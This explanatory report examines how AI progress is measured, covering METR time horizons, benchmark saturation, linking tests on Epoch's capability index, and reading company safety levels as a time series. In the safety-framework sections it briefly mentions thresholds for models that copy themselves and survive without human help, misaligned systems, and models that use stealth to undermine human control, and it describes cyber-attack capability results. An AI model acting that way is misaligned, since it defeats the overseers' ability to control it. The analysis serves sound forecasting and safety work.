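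Press accounts have already mixed up some of these figures. Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original chart as showing a doubling about every four months, but METR's original figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. Four months is closer to the 131 days METR calculated in January 2026 for models released since 2023.

In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A horizon based on tasks that a program can mark doesn't measure this kind of judgement. If METR combined both kinds of task in one horizon, adding more open-ended tasks could slow the measured trend even if models kept improving at the same rate on each kind.

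Readers also can't compare the 3.6-month figure with the earlier doubling times without knowing which older models METR ran on the new tasks. Rerunning GPT-4 would not have helped much, because it would presumably fail nearly every week-long task. The most useful older models to rerun are those, such as Opus 4.6, that can pass some of the new tasks but still fail some of the old ones.

Suppose a model released in February has a horizon of 12 hours on the old tasks, and one released in September has a horizon of 40 hours on the new ones. The horizon appears to double about every four months. But if the February model would have scored 18 hours on the new tasks, the real doubling time is about six months. The only way to find out is to run the February model on the new tasks.

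## Joining tests that no single generation of models spans

When two tests are a few months apart, a forecaster can usually find a model that passes some tasks and fails others on both. When they are several years apart, no such model exists, so a trend from 2023 to 2026 has to be built by linking a chain of tests. An error in linking two of them shifts the scores of every model beyond that link.

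### When a test stops separating models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when its scores can't reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that ceiling, it calls the test stagnant, because better models may spread out on it again.

Their saturation index compares the spread of the top scores with the noise in them:

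R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth-best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. A standard error normally depends on the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number so that a few very large tests don't dominate their results.

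Of 60 widely used text-based tests, 29 scored 0.7 or higher on the index, which is classed as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those 29 scored 0.9 or higher. Saturation was somewhat more common among older tests (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only 4 of the 60 tests were private.

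The share of tests counted as saturated depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90%, and the fifth-best scores 86%. With the square root, the test counts as having 20 questions and its index is 0.86 (high), but with all 400 questions the index is 0.05 (low). When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of the 60 tests stayed in the same band, although their order changed little. The ranking of tests by saturation is therefore more reliable than the estimate that about half of all tests are saturated.

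The index also doesn't separately measure how close scores are to the test's ceiling. Five models tied at 30% would get an index of 1, even though a better model could score much higher.

### Stuck at both ends

A saturated test can still separate older or weaker models, so its results are worth keeping. The difficulty is connecting them to the results of newer tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published scores on three mathematics tests of very different difficulty. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a hard competition for high-school students, and FrontierMath contains problems that can take a specialist hours or days. These are some of the scores from an early version of its data:

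| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (2023) | 70% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Not tested | 7% | 1% |
| o3, high setting (2025) | Not tested | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5, medium setting (2025) | Not tested | 87% | 25% |

People write a new test when the last one has become too easy for the best models, and they choose questions that those models mostly get wrong. Models from a year or two earlier get almost everything on the new test wrong. Developers also have little reason to run a new model on questions that its predecessors could already answer.

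Only five models in these data took both GSM8K and the mock AIME. They scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on the mock AIME. Because these scores are close to the ceiling of one test and the floor of the other, they are weak evidence of how much harder the mock AIME is. No model took both GSM8K and FrontierMath.

### Putting every test on one scale

Linking means placing scores from different tests on one scale by means of systems or questions they share. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, treating each test as if it were a single question. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula is:

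score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, the number the index reports. D is the test's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and σ is the logistic function written as F in earlier formulas. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The search doesn't use release dates or the computing power that went into each model. The current fit covers 59 tests and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

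With α = 1, a model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below the test's difficulty and one that scores 88% is about 2 units above it, so the two models are about 3 units apart.

Now suppose there is an old test and a new one, both with α = 1, and three models:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A, the oldest | 27% | Not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C, the newest | Not tested | 73% |

Models A and C have no test in common. But B is 3 units above A on the old test, and C is 3 units above B on the new one, so C is 6 units above A. This comparison depends entirely on B. If the new test had 50 questions and B had answered four fewer correctly, scoring 4% instead of 12%, the distance from A to C would be about 7.2 units.

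Real tests have different slopes. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are about equally difficult. But a model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML can therefore compare models that are much further apart. ARC-AGI gives a sharper comparison between models that are close together, unless they are all near its floor or ceiling.

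The scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, and so is the size of a point. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model on the scale those two scores define.

### Two answers near the ceiling

On a test with α = 1, scores of 97% and 99% are about 1.1 units apart, and so are scores of 50% and 75%. If the test has 100 questions, the first gap is two answers and the second is 25.

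A difference of two correct answers can easily be luck. If two models each have a 98% chance of answering any question correctly, their scores on 100 questions will differ by two or more over 40% of the time. A forecaster who relied on this test alone would often report a large difference between equally good models.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, estimates the effect in points on Epoch's index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts a model at 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, plus or minus 4. The second margin may be too wide, because the calculation assumes that all scores are equally noisy, and in practice they vary less near 0% and 100%. Even so, a score in the middle of a test's range is much more informative than one near the top.

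A perfect score is even harder to place, because the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. Epoch AI therefore records 100% as 99.9%. On a curve with α = 1, that score by itself would place the model 6.9 units above the test's difficulty, while 99% would place it 4.6 units above. The joint fit reduces this effect because it also uses the model's other scores, but it doesn't remove it. Tim H (2026) raised the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* in November, about two weeks after Epoch changed its method.

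In that change, Epoch moved to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability. Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this makes the index's uncertainty estimates better justified. To be included, an AI model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This excludes models with only extreme scores, but the fit still uses the extreme scores of models that qualify.

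### Wrong answers in the answer key

An error in the answer key matters most near the ceiling. Suppose that 5% of a test's keys are wrong and that models get no credit on those questions. The first two rows below compare models in the middle of the range and the last two compare models near the top:

| Questions the model can answer | Score with the faulty key | Position with a correct key | Position with the faulty key |
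|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 90% | 85.5% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 94% | 4.6 | 2.8 |

Positions are in units above the test's difficulty, again with α = 1. The gap between the two middling models hardly changes, but the gap between the two strong ones shrinks from 2.4 units to 1.0, so progress seems to slow as models get close to mastering the test. No model can score above 95% here unless it gives some of the same wrong answers as the key, which would be a sign that the answers had leaked into its training data.

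FrontierMath had a far higher error rate. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all four tiers. Mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that an ordinary test's answer key is free of errors.

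The best remedy is to rerun the old models on the corrected problems. For models with only an old score, Epoch AI rescales it so that the highest possible result is 100%. The first three tiers had an error rate of 43%, so Epoch AI divides scores on them by 0.57. GPT-5's 25% becomes 44%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1% becomes about 2%.

This rescaling is reasonable, but it assumes that the faulty problems were about as hard as the sound ones. It seems plausible that they were harder, since mistakes are easier to make in a long derivation. If so, the rescaled score is higher than the model would have got on the corrected test. Later models that took the corrected test had to solve those harder problems, so the trend would understate their progress.

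According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, fixing the errors raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The gaps between models, which a growth rate depends on, may still have changed.

### How an old score moves when nobody reruns the model

A new test can change the score of a model that never took it. In the earlier example, A was 6 units below C. Suppose testers add a third test, also with α = 1, on which B scores 50% and C scores 88%. This test puts C 2 units above B, while the other test that B and C both took puts C 3 units above B. A fit that gives the two tests equal weight would put C 2.5 units above B, which leaves A 5.5 units below C.

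If C is one of the models used to fix the scale, as GPT-5 is for Epoch's index, C's score can't change. Instead, A's score rises by half a unit, although A has answered no new questions.

Epoch AI tells users to expect slight shifts of this kind. In the early data, o3 scored about 144 and o1 about 141. Epoch AI later gave them 147 and 143. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, its lead over o3 fell from about 6 points to 3. The added tests probably explain only part of the change, because Epoch AI had also begun using each model's highest score on each test across different settings. A chart that combined the old o3 score with later scores for new models would mix two scales. Every point on a trend line should come from the same fit, and a forecaster should save the date and data of that fit.

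The oldest models have the fewest scores, so their estimates shift most easily. For this reason, the index normally leaves out models from before 2023. Epoch AI has since extended its data back to December 2021 to study changes in the speed of progress, but it calls the earlier estimates highly uncertain and advises caution in using them.

Scores for most of the older tests in the index, including GSM8K, come from developers' own reports, and developers may have published the results that made their models look good. Epoch counters this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it can't test old models that are no longer available. If flattering reports raise only the old models' scores, later progress looks slower than it was.

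### Whether the units are real

In 2026 a critic of these scales raised a more basic objection, which would apply even if every score were accurate. The critic argued that the index may rank models correctly, but that the distances between them come largely from assumptions. The psychologist Joel Michell has long complained similarly about mental tests, saying that psychologists assume intelligence is a quantity without checking.

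Scores of 27% and 88% are 3 units apart because Epoch chose the logistic function, which is conventional. The cumulative bell curve is another standard choice, and it is often impossible to tell from test scores which fits better. On the logistic curve, going from 97% to 99% is as large a step as going from 50% to 75%, but on the cumulative bell curve it is only two-thirds as large.

The critic considered this a minor problem as long as every test has the same curve. Changing the curve for all tests at once would alter some distances between neighbouring models but leave the broad rise over the years much the same. Even replacing every score on the index with the model's rank changes little, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

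The bigger difficulty is that test makers aim at current models. Suppose that AI's real gains halve every year, and that each new test covers a range of ability half as wide as the last. Each year, the best score on that year's test rises from 20% to 80%. If all the tests are modeled as equally wide, the estimated gain is 2.8 units every year, and a sharp slowdown looks like steady progress. Tests that covered wider and wider ranges could likewise hide an acceleration.

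The slope α exists to deal with this. If two models take both a wide test and a narrow one, their scores will be further apart on the narrow one, and the fit can give it a steeper slope. But α can only stretch or squeeze a curve, so it can't correct for tests whose curves have different shapes. It isn't clear why a rise from 20% to 40% should represent the same share of the progress a test measures on chess puzzles as on programming tasks. Statistical methods that allow each test its own shape recover the order of the models but little about the distances between them.

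This is why the critic doubted a piece of evidence that many forecasters rely on. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* treats the two trends as consistent. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024, at around the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the critic's analysis, tests released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the index came to consist more of what reasoning models do best, it could have risen faster without any change in the pace of general progress.

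METR's tasks have a similar join. The shortest come from one collection and most of the longer ones from another, and the trend line steepens at about the point where models could already complete the short ones. Long tasks may separate models more sharply because they require many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while a model with 95% accuracy per step completes it 60% of the time. So both bends could come from a switch to reasoning tests, in which case the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

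The evidence for this is circumstantial. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration. The argument predicts this, but we would also see it if progress had accelerated in some skills but not others. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives some indirect support. It refits the index with four kinds of ability instead of one, including "Legacy QA" and agentic ability. If old question-and-answer tests and newer agent tests measure partly different things, a single line through both does not measure the same thing throughout.

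The critic also argues that even a scale with perfectly equal units would measure only the odds of answering test questions correctly. Someone who is ten times as likely to win a maths quiz isn't necessarily ten times as good at maths.

### What survives the objection

A reader of the argument replied that a claim about fragile assumptions should come with a sensitivity test. The reader proposed refitting the index with other common curves, scoring each model only on tests older than the model, or letting a test's slope depend on whether the test came before or after the model. If the acceleration disappeared under any of these changes, the objection would be serious.

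The critic agreed that these were worth trying, but expected the acceleration to survive a change of curve and to weaken only slightly with older tests. The critic wouldn't have taken that as proof of a real acceleration, but would have counted a failure as strong evidence against it. This is a little unsatisfying, because an objection is hard to weigh when its proponent expects it to survive every available check. The critic also conceded that the abilities people care about may depend more on reasoning at the top of the range, in which case the new tests would have moved in the right direction.

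Epoch AI's case for the index begins with the fact that models good at one test tend to be good at others. Across 17 tests, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. This is decent evidence that one number can summarise a lot of what the tests measure. But rank correlations ignore the distances between scores, so they support the index's ordering of models and can't show that its units are equal.

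Epoch AI says the scale is linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope should mean faster or slower progress. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. For example, a 5-point gain once corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. It also acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies capability and that developers can tune models to particular tests.

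I think the objection leaves the order of models largely intact, at least where they are well separated. GPT-5, for example, is ahead of GPT-4 on any reasonable curve. Comparisons within a short period also hold up fairly well, provided the models took many of the same tests and scored in the middle of them. Claims that compare the speed of progress before and after a change of tests, such as the 2024 bend, are much weaker. The two sides disagree less on this than they seem to, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* names the shortage of tests that span enough model releases as the main limit on its analysis.

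### Choosing bridges and tests

A forecaster linking two neighbouring tests on one scale has to decide how many models should take both. Suppose an estimate of the distance between the tests based on one model's results has a typical error of 1 unit. Averaging the estimates from 5 models reduces the error to about 0.45, and averaging 20 reduces it to about 0.22.

Those figures assume that the errors are independent. For the five models that took both GSM8K and the mock AIME, they probably weren't, since all five scored near the ceiling on GSM8K and near the floor on the mock AIME. Adding more models like them would help very little. A few models that score between 20% and 80% on both tests would help more. If there are none, the forecaster needs another test of intermediate difficulty, which models with published weights can still take. To check how fragile a join is, the forecaster can refit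 the scale without each bridging model in turn. If dropping one model moves the old systems by several points, the trend depends on that model.

Saturated tests can no longer separate the best models, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test makers set rules in advance for revising or retiring them. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but dropping GSM8K from a long trend would discard most of the mathematical evidence about the models of 2023. GSM8K separated those models well. Llama 2's three smaller versions scored 17%, 34% and 42% on it, and the largest scored 70%.

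The forecaster can keep the test and treat only the extreme scores as bounds. A new model's 99% shows that it is well above the test's difficulty, but not how far above. Recording the score as "at least 95%" is safer than deleting it, which would also discard the fact that the model did well. Similarly, GPT-4's 1% on the mock AIME is good evidence that the model was weak at competition mathematics, but poor evidence of how weak. If treating extreme scores as bounds changes the trend a lot, the original slope depended on a handful of answers.

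The choice of test subjects also matters. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index that each use tests from only one field, such as software engineering or mathematics. A forecaster can use these to see whether a model's rise is general or comes from one field. They are a weaker check on the index's units, because they take each test's difficulty and slope from the general fit, and any errors in those values carry over.

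Ranks are worth reporting beside the scores because they don't depend on the size of a unit. If two analyses use different curves and still put the models in the same order, readers can trust the order. But ranks are a bad measure of how fast models improve. Suppose a company raises its best model's score from 140 to 150 over a year. The leading model moves up one place if the company releases only the final version, but ten places if it releases ten small upgrades along the way, even though the score rises by 10 points in both cases.

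## Reading safety levels as a time series

AI companies also publish safety levels, which rank their models more crudely. The levels come from safety frameworks, company policies that list the dangerous abilities to watch for and the precautions each one requires. Forecasters are tempted to plot these levels over time because they come with dates and concern the abilities people worry about most.

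Safety levels are ordinal, so the slope of a line through them means little. They can also mislead about when a change happened, or whether one happened at all.

### Three schemes and their revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4 of a policy the company first issued in September 2023. The first version introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and used the term for both models and the precautions around them. According to the policy's changelog, the term has covered only the precautions since October 2024, which makes older statements easy to misread. For example, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains the first version's levels as required precautions, although the term then also applied to models.

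In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and stopped defining ASLs for future models, though it still uses them to describe precautions already in place. For more capable models, it sets thresholds and says that a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is low. The thresholds cover help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic has redefined the automated research threshold twice since February.

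OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories. The April 2025 revision, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, kept only High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could create unprecedented routes. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

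The revision also moved persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI had rated its model o1-preview Medium for persuasion in September 2024, but the framework no longer has that level or that category. The remaining labels also don't mean the same thing in every category. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High in biology or cybersecurity triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, but High in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls.

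Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. The company said in a September 2025 post that it had "sharpened" these definitions. It later added a note to the post about a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025).

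| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, with a rewrite under way in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What a level describes | Precautions | Ability in one category | Ability in one category |
| Main changes | Levels stop describing models (2024); no levels for future models (2026) | Four levels become two; persuasion removed (2025) | Definitions sharpened (2025); lower tier added (2026) |

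A chart that put all three companies on one axis would mix precautions with abilities. Anthropic could raise its precautions without releasing a more capable model, and a forecaster who read ASLs as a measure of capability would mistakenly record an increase in capability.

### Why a level can rise without a jump

In this invented example, a company's best system improves by 10 points every year:

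| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying score | 38 | 48 | 58 | 68 |
| Level, with boundaries at 40 and 70 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Level, with boundaries at 40 and 65 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With the first pair of boundaries, safety appears to jump in 2024 and then make no progress for two years. With the upper boundary at 65, it appears to jump again in 2026. Both jumps are ordinary 10-point gains that happened to cross a boundary.

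The company may have a good reason to lower the boundary, such as new evidence that a system scoring 65 could do serious harm. But if it makes the change in 2026 and publishes only the new level, readers can't tell that the 2026 system would still have been Level 2 under the old rule. As with a change of weights, the company can fix this by grading every system under both rules.

Anthropic moved a boundary the other way in October 2024. Its 2023 policy would have raised the safety level for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic then decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for ASL-3 precautions, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing but doesn't itself raise the safety level.

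The precautions a level requires can change too. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic said of that activation that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which concerned help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic also said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so the activation didn't mean it had found the dangerous ability.

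Under a rule like this, the level depends partly on how uncertain the testers are. Suppose the boundary is at 70 and testers put one model at 58, plus or minus 9, and its successor at 61, plus or minus 10. The first model's true score could be as high as 67, so they can rule out Level 3. The second model's could be as high as 71, so they can't. The level rises after a gain of 3 points, and it wouldn't have risen if the second margin had been 8 instead of 10. Margins tend to widen when tests saturate, so a company that runs out of hard tests may have to raise its levels even if progress is slow.

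OpenAI later reached its top cybersecurity level, Critical, in two steps. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had designated the model Critical after further tests. OpenAI released the model two days later with its *Safety overview* (2026). A forecaster could use any of these three dates for the first Critical model, but needs to apply the same rule to other companies. If ASL-3 counts from the day Anthropic could no longer rule out the relevant capability, Critical should count from 7 August.

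Google's definition of its Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness includes this kind of uncertainty. A model reaches the level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further precautions, the model could significantly undermine human control. Better evidence could therefore lower a model's level even if the model has not changed.

Some thresholds also depend on how people use a model. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. If a company gave an existing model access to more of its internal systems, the model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable.

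Both companies avoid one source of drift by using a fixed baseline. When Google judges how much a model would help an attacker, it compares that with what the attacker could do in a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. If the baseline were whatever was already available, it would rise every year, and a new model would need greater abilities to reach the same level. Google's precautions can still drift, because it may accept more risk from a model if equally capable ones are already public.

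### When reclassifying raises every average

Moving systems between levels can also distort a forecaster's average for each level. Cancer researchers call this stage migration, which Feinstein, Sosin and Wells described in 1985 in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*. The paper compared lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group at every stage.

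Much of this improvement came from better scans. Doctors in 1977 could see small secondary tumours that earlier doctors had missed, so they assigned some patients to a more advanced stage. These patients were sicker than the others in the early stage but healthier than most in the advanced stage, so moving them raised average survival in both stages without anyone living longer. When Feinstein and colleagues grouped patients by symptoms, which the new scans couldn't change, survival in the two periods was similar.

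The same thing can happen with AI systems. Suppose an upper level contains systems scoring 62, 80 and 90, and a lower level contains systems scoring 45 and 50. The company then raises the boundary from 60 to 65, which moves the system scoring 62 down a level:

| | Upper level | Lower level | All five systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before | 77.3 | 47.5 | 65.4 |
| Average after | 85.0 | 52.3 | 65.4 |

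A forecaster who looked only at the levels would conclude that both the more dangerous and the less dangerous systems had become more capable. But the average for all five systems is unchanged, because none of them improved. In a real trend, new systems would join at the same time as the revision, so the overall average would change too. The forecaster would then need to do what Feinstein and colleagues did and sort every system by something the revision didn't affect, such as the old boundary.

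### The argument over emergent abilities

AI researchers had a similar argument about thresholds in 2023, over whether larger language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. On one arithmetic test, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Such jumps worried people who study AI risk, because a dangerous ability might appear with little warning.

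Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Over 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under one of two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement.

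As with METR's long tasks, small gains per step add up. If a model must get 20 independent steps right in a row, the results are:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The last improvement in accuracy is only 4 points, but it raises full success by 46 points. A forecaster who saw only the second column would think progress had sped up.

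Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, answered that people often care about full success. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and partial credit may reward useless answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had not claimed that models could never gain abilities suddenly.

Later work suggests that scoring alone does not explain some jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Real jumps can still be predictable, however. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave weaker models extra training on a task and used the results to estimate when stronger models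 would succeed without it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

For many dangers, all-or-nothing success is the right measure, since an intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to steal a file doesn't have the file. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks that require a series of steps to attack. On one network, Cooling Tower, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed all 10, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

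That difference could come from a fairly modest gain in skill. If an attack had 20 independent steps, a model with 94% accuracy per step would complete it about 3 times in 10. A model with 85% accuracy per step would complete it only 4% of the time, and would have about a two-in-three chance of failing all 10 attempts. Full success shows that attackers could now do something they couldn't before. Accuracy per step is more useful for forecasting, because it starts to rise while the rate of full success is still zero.

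### A jump inside one level

The opposite error is to miss a real jump because it happens between two boundaries. If four systems released a year apart score 41, 43, 67 and 69, and the boundaries are at 40 and 70, all four are Level 2. The chart is flat, although the third system scored 24 points higher than the second.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, combining about fifteen tests into a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. Most of the tests involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead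 (1 to 5 months).

None of the four Anthropic thresholds described above measures hacking, so a chart based on them wouldn't show this jump. A chart based on OpenAI's cybersecurity scale might not have shown it either. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and before Astra it still rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical. A strict grader could also have rated Mythos Preview High, though a cautious one might have said in April that Critical couldn't be ruled out, and the chart would then have shown a rise.

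Saturated tests had hidden the jump in much the same way. Some people compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 and found little difference, partly because both models scored near the top of the tests and partly because some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. The gap became clear when testers used the April version and harder tests came out. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a complete attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%.

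The 7-month figure depends on how well Epoch AI joined the new tests to the old ones. Much of the lead comes from tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and critics' objection to the main index, that its tests change, also applies here. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of ExploitGym's flaws a perfect attacker could exploit. It used 65% and found that any figure of 50% or more gave similar results.

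Other assessments seem to disagree about whether there was a jump. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that recent models are in line with long-term trends. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, where researchers had predicted a score of 87% for early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of the year, and Mythos scored 93%. But this benchmark is weak evidence about hacking because it tests fixing software rather than attacking it, is close to saturation, and is affected by memorised answers.

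The AI Security Institute's more relevant *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges (short hacking puzzles) and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the model fit the existing trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become frightening. Both claims could be true, since a steady gain in skill can suddenly make complete attacks possible.

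A single cybersecurity level would also combine finding flaws with exploiting them, and these two abilities may have changed by different amounts. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump in exploiting flaws but not in finding them. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but much of the rise may have come from searching harder, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

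### What to publish beside a level

A company can make its levels much more useful by publishing the underlying test results, the distance to the boundary and the version of the definition. It should also state whether it found the ability or merely couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's announcements about Astra contain some of this:

| | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Critical not ruled out | Critical |
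| Evidence | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Further tests, including working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
| Definition | Two conditions, either of which is enough | The same two conditions |
| Distance to the boundary | Not given | Not given |

The first condition is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI repeated both conditions in September, so the definition didn't change between the two announcements. This matters because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

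It is harder to report how far a model is from a boundary when the boundary is described in words rather than set as a number. OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, but it didn't specify how many systems count as "many". A company could choose ten hardened systems in advance, set the boundary at six, and report how many a model broke into without help. If one model broke into two and the next broke into five, readers would see most of the rise before the level changed.

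Astra's 100% on ExploitBench doesn't give a distance either. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Running older models on the new test makes a single label part of a trend. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke in much less often than Astra.

Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, so they roughly indicate how close a model is to a critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summarises a case in which the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Google may move an alert threshold if it decides that a model which crossed it is still far from the critical level. A later model could then score higher without setting off an alert, so the alerts also need version numbers.

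The underlying results matter most once a model reaches the top of the scale. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so if Astra's successors are better at hacking, they will still be rated Critical.

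## Fitting the trend and testing for acceleration

Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met one of its thresholds, which concerns how fast its models are improving. To check such a claim, a forecaster has to estimate a slope from a table of scores. Two careful people can get quite different slopes from the same table, because they have to decide which models to include, what kind of curve to fit, and where to allow a breakpoint (a date at which the fitted line can change slope).

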